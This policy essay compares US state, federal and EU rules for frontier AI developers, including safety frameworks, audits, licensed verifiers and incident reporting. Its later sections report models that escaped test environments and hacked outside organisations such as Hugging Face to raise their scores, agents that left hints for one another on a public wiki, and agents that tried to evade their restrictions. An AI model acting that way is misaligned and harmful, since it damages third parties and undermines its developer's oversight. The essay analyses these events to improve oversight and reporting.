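Both systems require developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. In California, a developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company that had promised outside testing before every release, but whose testing was running late, could drop the promise on 1 March, release the model on 2 March, publish the new framework on 31 March and argue that it had complied throughout. Nothing in SB 53 forbids a weaker framework. Under the Code, the new version would still have to be state-of-the-art, and the company would have to send it to the AI Office, with a log of the changes, within five business days. Signatories must also update the Model Report for each of their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or a better one is about to replace it.

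| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) | EU Code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | Framework duty from January 2028 | Voluntary; published July 2025 |
| Framework | Describes the approach to ten topics | Describes the same topics "in detail" | As in California | State-of-the-art, with measurable risk tiers |
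| Limit on release | Only what the framework contains | Only what the framework contains | Only what the framework contains | Developer must find the risks acceptable |
| Public sees | Framework and risk summaries | Framework and risk summaries | The same, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries where necessary |
| Officials receive | Summaries on internal use | Summaries on internal use | Summaries on internal use | Full framework and Model Report |

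### Who signed the Code, and the rules elsewhere

The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that accepted the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Euronews (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". TechInformed reported that no Chinese company was among the first signatories, and the Commission's list includes none of the big Chinese developers.

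Refusing to sign does not exempt Meta from the AI Act. Meta must show compliance in some other way, whereas the Commission concentrates on whether signatories follow the Code, as it explained in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*. The safety chapter may never apply to most of the 21 companies, since the experts who led its drafting assumed that it would cover only the roughly 5 to 15 providers with the most advanced models.

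South Korea has the closest equivalent to these duties outside Europe and the United States. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models above a compute threshold to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and to submit the results to the government. The act emphasizes reporting to officials rather than a public framework. China's 2023 rules for public generative AI services rely on security assessments and registration with the authorities, and focus largely on the content the services generate for users. The United Kingdom has relied on voluntary cooperation. In 2025, the drafters of the EU's safety chapter praised Britain's AI Security Institute for its technical staff but remarked that it had no regulation to enforce.

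### Why California rejected SB 1047 and accepted SB 53

California's legislature had passed a much more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of at least $100 million, and some fine-tuned versions of them. Developers would have needed the ability to shut a model down completely, which was among the bill's most controversial requirements. Companies renting out large computing clusters would have had to check who their customers were, and auditors would also have had duties. Experts told CSIS that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

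Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold and reserves its main duties for large companies. The weight of the duties probably mattered more than their scope, since a veto that was really about neglecting small models should have ruled out SB 53 too. Industry had strongly opposed SB 1047, while SB 53 mostly turned existing practice into law. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, and the only problem was that not all of them reported consistently. Large developers had little reason to fight a law that required documents they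 were already publishing. The expert report that Newsom commissioned after the veto had also recommended transparency. He called the new law a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

New York made the same change within a single bill, the RAISE Act. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred a developer from deploying a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to amend it. She objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York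 Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. They replaced the text with one close to California's and removed the ban on risky deployment.

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes the result as an emerging patchwork of state laws, while Davis Wright Tremaine sees a de facto national standard. The second description is more accurate for safety frameworks, because a company can use one good framework in all three states, although in Illinois it will also have to pay for a yearly audit.

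### Principles or detailed rules

Hochul's complaint is often made about laws based on principles. A principle such as "Do not create an unreasonable risk" leaves a developer unsure what it must do. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts such principles with specific rules, such as a requirement to test for dangerous capabilities by following a particular published protocol.

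Rules specify what the developer must do and are easier to enforce, because an official only has to check whether the developer followed the protocol. But they become outdated quickly, and they encourage companies to treat compliance as a formality. A protocol written for chatbots in 2023 would have missed much of what matters in a model that works for hours with tools. Principles can still apply as models change, and they suit a regulator that does not yet know which precautions work. They are harder to enforce, since officials have to judge each case and expect the company to dispute their judgment.

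Most requirements fall between these extremes, and a single law can mix them. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with principles, having regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers apply them, and urgently building up regulators' expertise. They would then make the requirements more specific as people learn what works, though some could be specific from the start.

This advice depends on seven assumptions, which they set out openly:

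- people understand the risks poorly, and the risks are changing fast;
- many safety practices are still new;
- developers are best placed to invent better ones;
- developers' incentives do not match the public interest;
- regulators lack expertise and information;
- regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules;
- developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

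If some of these are false, a regime with more rules may be better. Most still look right in 2026. The last is easy to accept for companies with revenues above $500 million. The fourth and fifth are in tension, though, because companies with the wrong incentives need close supervision and regulators without expertise cannot provide it. The EU safety chapter's drafters recognized this problem in 2025, when they supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the AI Act to 200.

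The American states adopted only part of this approach. They let developers work out the details, but they did not enact the principle that models must be acceptably safe, and they gave no official the job of judging whether a framework is good enough. The Code is closer to what Schuett and colleagues proposed. It sets a principle (proceed only if the risks are acceptable), details a procedure for applying it, and lets an office see the full reasoning.

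The laws also differ in how easily they can be made more specific. New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the RAISE Act. California would need another statute to add substantial new duties. The EU need only revise the Code, which the safety chapter's drafters suggested doing about every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases.

### Whether companies follow their own frameworks

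The obvious objection is that companies write the standard the law then holds them to. A careful company might promise not to release a model until two outside teams have each spent 100 hours failing to break its safeguards, while a less careful one might promise only "appropriate safeguards". A breach of the first promise would be far easier to prove, so a legal duty to comply with the framework gives companies a reason to promise less.

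Supporters of disclosure reply that publishing a framework makes breaches visible and that the law makes them punishable. Before 2026, a developer that ignored its framework mainly risked embarrassment. Now California's law requires developers to follow their frameworks, and New York's makes failure to do so a violation that carries a fine. Publication also lets customers, journalists and rival companies see which developers have promised little.

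This reply is convincing for clear promises, but much less so for vague ones or for breaches that outsiders cannot see. New York's requirement for detail and the Code's requirement for state-of-the-art frameworks both address vagueness, but officials have to enforce them. Detecting hidden breaches will depend mostly on auditors and employees.

Studies so far provide more evidence about what companies promise than about what they do. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched leading companies' public documents for passages matching the safety measures in the Code's third draft. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies, so the draft contained little that was entirely new to the industry. But a matching passage shows only that a company has written about a practice, and the study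 did not assess legal compliance.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares eight companies' practices with the Code. It lists frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. A disclosure law would add the most for developers like these three, if it could apply to them.

Ratings of voluntary pledges are harsher. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, grades companies on how well they have kept the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which leading developers signed in Seoul in May 2024. CSIS reports that Anthropic received the best grade, a B-minus, and that the other leading developers got a C or worse. Letter grades involve a good deal of judgment, but SaferAI's scores for risk management are also low.

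The first public dispute under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, and the Midas Project interpreted the framework as requiring protections at that level against misbehavior by the model itself. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, that it had meant to require those protections only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, and that it had complied with the law. The Midas Project could read the framework because OpenAI had published it, but OpenAI had written the disputed wording and could change it.

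## Outside audits and licensed verifiers

An outside auditor could have settled part of that dispute by checking which protections GPT-5.3-Codex had and asking the framework's drafters what they had meant. This would have been a *compliance audit*, which checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework. If OpenAI had kept to its framework as written, the auditor would have had to pass it, even if the protections were too weak for the model. An *adequacy assessment* judges whether the framework and the safeguards reduce risk enough.

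Suppose a developer makes three promises about cyberattacks in its framework. Before each release, staff will give the model 50 known software flaws and count how many it can exploit. If it exploits more than 25, the company will monitor users' requests more closely. Two named executives will sign the decision. The next model exploits 19, the executives sign, and the company releases it with ordinary monitoring. A compliance auditor reads the test log, checks the signatures and passes the company.

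An adequacy assessor examines the test itself. Staff gave the model one attempt at each flaw and no tools, whereas a real attacker would let it work for days with the best tools available. Under those conditions, the model exploits 41 of the flaws. The company passes the audit because it kept all its promises, but it fails the assessment because its test understated what the model could do, so the closer monitoring never began. A company can also fail the audit and pass the assessment if it has excellent safeguards but an executive forgets to sign.

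### Compliance audits in Illinois and in the federal bill

Illinois has enacted SB 315, which requires large developers to have an independent auditor check every year, from January 2028, whether they follow their frameworks. Because the audit covers only compliance, it cannot make up for a weak framework. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports that no state had required such an audit before and that Anthropic and OpenAI took part in negotiating the law.

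The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require a similar yearly audit of every large frontier developer and stop states from requiring their own. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, and the developer could not tie the fee to the result. The auditor would have access to records, staff and systems, including unredacted versions of anything the developer had published. The auditor would report whether the developer had "substantially complied", explain any material departures, and assess internal controls, such as whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real authority. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

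The developer could also require the auditor to work on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. Such rules protect trade secrets, but an auditor without notes will struggle to defend a critical finding that the developer disputes.

### How the FRONTIER Act would license verifiers

The bill would require adequacy assessments only for very large frontier developers. Each would have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body the government has licensed for this work. The sponsors' June 2026 draft applied the requirement to every large frontier developer. In a question-and-answer sheet on that draft, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) justified using private bodies by saying they are more agile than a federal regulator.

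An organisation seeking a licence would submit a plan to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The plan would describe its tests and methods, how these would keep up with the technology, how it would prescribe corrections and check that developers make them, and who would do the work. The Under Secretary could grant the licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry. Every element of the plan would also have to be adequate to ensure "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines by weighing a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risk. Read literally, this is a very high bar, since nobody yet has methods that can ensure this.

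A licensed independent verification organization (IVO) would have continuing access to the developer's unredacted documents, staff and systems, and its work would cover the developer's internal use of models as well as released models. The developer could impose only security rules narrowly tailored to protect its secrets. The IVO would have to disclose any material limit on its access in its report.

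The IVO would decide how often to report, with a minimum of once every six months. Each report would start a fixed timetable:

1. The IVO sends the report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same moment, so the developer has no chance to soften it first. The report lists weaknesses and the corrections they need.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done or will do.
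3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those steps are enough.
4. By day 30, the developer sends the Under Secretary a response that includes this opinion, and publishes a summary of the assessment with a redacted copy.

If the IVO learns something, such as a previously unnoticed capability, that overturns an earlier favourable finding, it must report again within seven days. If it concludes that a model's inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours so that the Secretary can consider an emergency order. A column in Accounting Today objects that the whole bill responds to problems only after somebody discovers them. That is a fair criticism of incident reports but less so of these assessments, which are meant to find weak safeguards before they fail.

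An IVO would lose its licence if it submitted a misleading plan, seriously departed from its plan, lost its independence or relied on methods that technology had made obsolete. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke the licence if models the IVO had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO could show that it had identified the weakness and recommended adequate corrections that the developer had failed to make.

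A developer could ignore those corrections at little legal risk. The fines in this part of the bill, up to $1 million per violation per day, apply only to a developer that refuses access, misses a deadline or misleads the government. A developer that meets every deadline could therefore receive a signed opinion that its plans are inadequate and change nothing without being fined. The Under Secretary's regulations could make some corrections mandatory. Otherwise, the developer would mainly face bad publicity until the danger became imminent.

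Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that developed and promoted the IVO model, supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps early. On 19 November Trahan outlined revisions that would let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. The revisions would also require audits of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The bill's Republican author, Jay Obernolte, had not signed on to the changes. A week after the outline, Trahan had not published the text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

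According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's draft bill would also rely on outside evaluators. They would register with the Commerce Department, review each developer regularly and report imminent risks within 72 hours.

### Regulatory markets and private governance

The idea of licensing private bodies to compete as AI regulators owes most to Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), she and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments set the goals of AI regulation and require companies to buy regulatory services from a licensed private regulator. Because companies could choose and switch regulators, the regulators would compete on cost and efficiency and have a reason to invent better methods, including ones that use AI.

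Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, explains why frontier models are hard to regulate by ordinary means. Officials can buy a car or a medical device, take it apart and use published science to predict how it will perform. They cannot do this with a closed model, and the people who know most about it have a duty of secrecy to their employer. Regulatory markets are meant to attract private money and talent to solve such problems.

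Ball drew heavily on this work for his 2025 proposal but made joining voluntary. A developer that opted in would follow the published standards of a licensed private body and undergo an audit about once a year. In return, people harmed by customers' misuse of its models could not sue it in tort unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball wanted the private system to compete with the courts, so a developer could stay out if it preferred the ordinary risk of lawsuits. The weakness is that the least careful developers may be the ones that stay out, though they could still be sued.

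The FRONTIER Act would make verification compulsory, as Hadfield and Clark proposed, but would give verifiers a smaller role than either they or Ball did. An IVO would examine, recommend and report, while the private regulators in both earlier designs would also write the rules developers must follow. The bill would instead let the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for frameworks and assessments. Ball would deny the licensing authority broad power to make rules, for fear of political interference. The bill would shield IVOs, but not developers, from most lawsuits over catastrophes.

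### Voluntary arrangements

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine describes the four layers of control that it asks of companies training and deploying frontier models:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment and stop it from breaking into other systems;
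- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the whole arrangement and receives reports from the people running it.

The accord creates no legal duties, and Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The accord also names no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The evaluator checks whether the controls work as intended, which is closer to a compliance audit than to an adequacy assessment, so the imagined developer with the weak cyber test would probably pass.

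Two of the signatories have since given outsiders much closer access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six employees of METR, the nonprofit evaluator, had access similar to that of Anthropic's staff. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic's other evaluators see less and have narrower rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each for an agreed scope of work.

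| Arrangement | Access | Who publishes | What the company may remove or delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (voluntary) | Similar to an employee's, for six people | METR; Anthropic has no veto | Can require narrow redactions |
| Four assessors at OpenAI (voluntary) | Within an agreed scope | Each assessor | Can redact confidential information and request delays |
| IVO under the FRONTIER Act (pending bill) | Everything reasonably necessary for the assessment | The developer, within 30 days | Can redact for listed reasons, such as trade secrets; the Under Secretary can review this |

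On paper, METR has at least as much freedom at Anthropic as an IVO would have under the bill, and it can publish its findings itself. Delays could matter more than redactions because a warning about a model is most useful before the model's release, so even a few weeks' wait may be too long.

Under the bill, the Under Secretary would receive each IVO report directly and could ask for the unredacted version and the supporting material, so a company's redactions would hide information only from the public. The bill would also make verification permanent. A company can let a voluntary agreement lapse after a critical report, but under the bill a very large developer could only switch to another IVO.

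### Who pays the verifier

That possibility of replacement is a serious weakness. The bill requires a developer to "retain" an IVO, so the developer would choose its own examiner and presumably pay it. The ban on tying fees to results appears only in the rules for compliance audits, though the Under Secretary must write conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs. The market would also be tiny. If six companies qualified as very large and three IVOs shared them equally, each IVO would have two clients and would lose half its business if one left.

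The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors, whom they chose and paid. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants. Under the existing system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had some of their readings measured again. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution.

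Paying auditors differently and checking their work made them much more honest. But anyone with the right instrument can remeasure a chimney's emissions, and no comparable instrument exists for checking whether an AI company's safeguards are adequate.

Licences and rules do not guarantee careful audits. Financial auditing has both, and has had far longer than AI auditing to settle its methods, yet it still produces much poor work. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States, found that the audit firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion in 46 percent of the audits it reviewed in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024. For the four biggest firms, the 2024 figure was 20 percent. These figures overstate the failure rate of auditing as a whole, because inspectors pick some audits for their risk and a deficient audit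 does not mean that the company's accounts were wrong.

Fathom proposes that verifiers compete under a single public standard and lose their licences if their work does not hold up in practice. Ball's proposal would also give developers a reason to avoid verifiers with a reputation for leniency. If a lax verifier lost its licence, all the developers it had certified would lose their protection from lawsuits, including those that had done nothing wrong.

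Catastrophes are too rare to reveal which verifiers are lenient, which weakens these replies. Suppose a careful verifier keeps the chance of catastrophe at each client to 1 percent a year, while a lenient one allows 2 percent. If each has two clients for five years, the careful verifier has a 90 percent chance of a clean record (0.99^10) and the lenient one an 82 percent chance (0.98^10). A company could learn almost nothing from a clean record about which verifier to trust, and the records would differ only after a catastrophe had happened.

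Revoking a license may also be hard. When Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after its prosecution over the Enron scandal, the world's five big accounting firms became four. A government with only three licensed IVOs would hesitate to close one, and in Ball's design doing so would also expose all of that verifier's clients to lawsuits.

Government therefore has to check verifiers' work directly, long before any disaster. The FRONTIER Act would allow this by letting the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. Such an assessment would resemble the repeat measurements in Gujarat if a different IVO did it. The bill has no equivalent of the random assignment or the central pool. But it would charge large developers fees to pay for a federal register, so Congress could fund verifiers in a similar way.

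### Whether enough qualified people exist

Anthropic's and OpenAI's arrangements both include METR, which suggests that few organisations can do this work. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who wants mandatory government reviews before release, argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace such reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Clearances matter most for biological, chemical and nuclear risks, where the details a tester needs may be secret.

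The bill's drafters expected a shortage of IVOs. The duty to retain one would begin at least a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first IVO able to take on a client. This avoids imposing a duty that nobody could meet, but the duty would never begin if no applicant qualified. An IVO could subcontract specialised work, such as testing whether a model gives help with pathogens, but would remain responsible for the result. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are.

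The need for independence makes the shortage worse, because many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for frontier developers and may own shares in them. Ball suggests making verifiers' staff sell such shares, keeping recent industry employees off verifiers' boards and capping the proportion of staff who come from the industry. A strict cap would protect independence but reduce verifiers' expertise. For the first few years it may be better to accept former employees who have sold their shares than to license verifiers who cannot tell when a developer's test is weak.

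### How reliable the tests are

Even an honest and well-staffed verifier is limited by the available tests, partly for statistical reasons. If a model fails dangerously in a fraction *p* of its uses, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance at 5 percent gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. A verifier that runs 10,000 trials without a failure can therefore conclude, with 95 percent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If the public uses the model 100 million times a day, up to about 30,000 dangerous failures a day would be consistent with that result.

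This calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use. Attackers search for inputs that make a model fail, so their success rate can be much higher than the failure rate in a random sample. It also assumes that a model that detects a test behaves as it would in real use.

Verifiers also can't easily predict where to look. Hadfield describes researchers who trained a model on insecure computer code. The model became good at writing insecure code, but it also advised a user who was unhappy in marriage to hire a hitman. A verifier who had tested only the model's programming would have missed this. Testing can itself be dangerous. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

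Auditing may become even harder as models grow more capable. Nat Purser, US policy director at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits for all frontier developers, says it is getting harder to understand why models do what they do, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act prescribes no tests and relies on the threat of revocation to make IVOs keep their methods up to date. But this threat is useful only when better methods exist. Until then, verifiers should rely less on test scores and more on what they can establish directly, such as who can copy the weights, whether anyone reads the monitoring alerts, and whether the company has ever delayed a release because of a bad result. Gathering this evidence requires long access to a company's staff and records, which is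 the best argument for putting evaluators inside the company.

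## Incident reports, registers and protection for whistleblowers

A developer can read its models' logs, test them without safeguards and watch its own staff use them before release. Few government officials will ever have that access, so governments mostly know what developers tell them. Legislators can require developers to register and to report incidents, and they can protect employees who come forward. A series of breaches in 2026 showed that the reporting rules have large gaps.

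### The 2026 testing incidents

In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. About a week later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on hacking tasks, with their usual refusals reduced. The models escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get a higher score, according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*.

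Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and announced on 30 July that three versions of Claude had entered the systems of three outside organisations (The Straits Times, *Anthropic’s models gained unauthorised ‘real-world’ access during testing*). Meta disclosed a similar breach of one company on 5 August. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) traces both cases to configuration errors that left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic and Meta had both been working with Irregular, which runs cybersecurity tests for developers.

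In another case, between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used a German wiki for programmers to leave results and hints for later agents. Four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). Some of the agents also tried to get around their own restrictions. As far as anyone has said, this case did not involve a hacking test.

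Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion into its systems, and outsiders documented the activity on the wiki. Developers know far more about their models than governments do, but don't always know what their models are doing.

### What developers must report, and how fast

California's SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) sets out the conditions attached to the first and third:

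- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, if this results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model, if this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

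New York and Illinois copied this list. The injury condition makes little sense for stolen weights. If a thief copies a model in March and somebody uses the copy to hurt people in October, the state laws make the theft reportable only in October, when nobody can recall the copy. The pending FRONTIER Act would remove the injury condition for both weights and loss of control.

| Law | Is theft of weights or loss of control reportable? | Who receives the report | Normal deadline |
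|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Only if it causes death or injury | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Only if it causes death or injury | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| SB 315 (from January 2027) | Only if it causes death or injury | Illinois's emergency management agency and Attorney General | 72 hours |
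| FRONTIER Act (pending bill) | Yes | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and Code (Act in force; Code voluntary) | Under the Act, only if it leads to a listed harm; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | The European Commission's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |

All four American texts shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The developer must then alert a suitable authority, such as the police.

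The 72-hour deadlines also start earlier than California's. They run from when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, while California's 15 days run from when the developer discovers the incident. If a security team has strong evidence of an incident on 1 March and confirms it on 20 March, the New York report is due on 4 March, but the developer could argue that it has until 4 April to report in California.

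The reports are short. California asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description and whether the event involved internal use of a model, according to the law's text on Counsel Stack. Members of the public can also report incidents. The reports are exempt from public records requests, but from January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary with anonymised figures. New York's first such summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

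### Whether the 2026 breaches were reportable in America

SB 53 was the only American frontier law in force when the breaches happened, and it covered OpenAI. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research group LawAI (the Institute for Law & AI), lists OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers in January 2026. But OpenAI probably had no duty to report the Hugging Face breach, because nobody is known to have been injured and the damage seems to have been far below $1 billion.

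The remaining possible ground for a report is deception. The exception for tests designed to provoke models into deceiving their developer might not apply, because this test was designed to measure hacking. But a model can break out of a test environment without deceiving anyone, and OpenAI could also dispute that the episode showed a higher catastrophic risk. If a report was due, OpenAI had to submit it to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

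The breaches at Anthropic and Meta raise the same doubts, and it is also unclear whether the models involved count as frontier models. Neither company was on LawAI's January list of publicly known frontier developers, and Kaplan's December article put most of the Claude models released in 2026 below the compute threshold. California encourages, but does not require, reports about models that are not frontier models.

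California's Attorney General sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach in November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes claims of public nuisance and unfair competition but does not mention any failure to file an incident report. The Attorney General called the breach one of "80 known incidents". OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major laboratory has found.

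New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force. A similar breach next year would raise the same questions under both laws, but the deadline for reporting it would be 72 hours instead of 15 days.

The FRONTIER Act would probably have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of having good reason to think its models were responsible. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected to calling the breach a loss of control because the models were pursuing a task OpenAI had given them. Irregular said that the Meta case involved no escape from a test environment. A company could use either argument to avoid reporting.

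Neither argument is very convincing as a reading of a safety law. Anthropic gave its models a task but did not intend them to enter other organisations' systems, and it discovered that they had only when it reviewed old tests. An official would want to know about such an entry whether it resulted from the model's capabilities or a configuration error. Congress could settle the question by making any unauthorised entry into another organisation's systems reportable.

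### The gap in the EU's definition

The EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents" and possible corrective measures. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction *of an AI system* that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
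- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Lawyers at LawAI have identified a gap in the definition. Legislators wrote it for AI systems, which are finished products such as software that screens job applicants, but a model is only a component of such products. If a thief copies a model's weights, no system has malfunctioned and the four harms may not have happened yet, so on a literal reading the provider has nothing to report.

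The Code of Practice defines the duty to report serious incidents more broadly. It includes serious cybersecurity breaches, such as cyberattacks, the theft of model weights or a model copying its own weights to an outside system. A signatory must make a first report of such a breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. The deadline is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for most other harms.

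The argument for treating stolen weights as a reportable incident rests on the Act's purpose. The Act requires these providers to secure their models against theft, and its recitals refer to serious incidents caused by a model's "development or use". A reporting duty that excluded stolen weights would miss one of the main events the other duties are meant to prevent. This argument is sound as policy but may not succeed in court, because a voluntary code cannot expand a statutory definition. Meta, which did not sign the Code, could rely on the Act's literal wording.

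*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the Act but that future breaches may not be. One reason is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they go on the market. The breach involved both GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been released, and an unreleased model. If the unreleased model had broken out alone, OpenAI could have argued that it did not have to report the breach, although the Commission considers that a provider's duties cover a model's whole life.

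OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their July incidents before announcing them, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. As signatories, they had five days to report the breaches if these were serious enough. Meta's only deadline for reporting a serious breach was "without undue delay". OpenAI later filed an incident report about the German wiki. It did not file one about another incident, known as RubyGems, as a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office already knew of that incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv notes that the Act is unclear about how serious an incident must be, so OpenAI may or may not have been required to report it.

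### Near misses and the duty to look

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The state laws require developers to report a near miss only when a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a higher catastrophic risk. A large developer might mention other near misses in its periodic summaries of risk assessments on internal use, but it need not list events there. The FRONTIER Act would cover many more near misses, since any loss of control would count.

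Reports of near misses are valuable because catastrophes are too rare to learn from. Pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA since the 1970s, and investigators use the reports to find dangerous patterns before they cause a crash. The difficulty with AI is the number of incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents by late September, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. If developers had to file 30,000 separate reports and an official spent half an hour on each, the reviews would take 15,000 hours, or a year's work for about eight people. It would be better to require developers to report promptly when a model enters someone else's systems, and to report lesser events as regular totals with examples.

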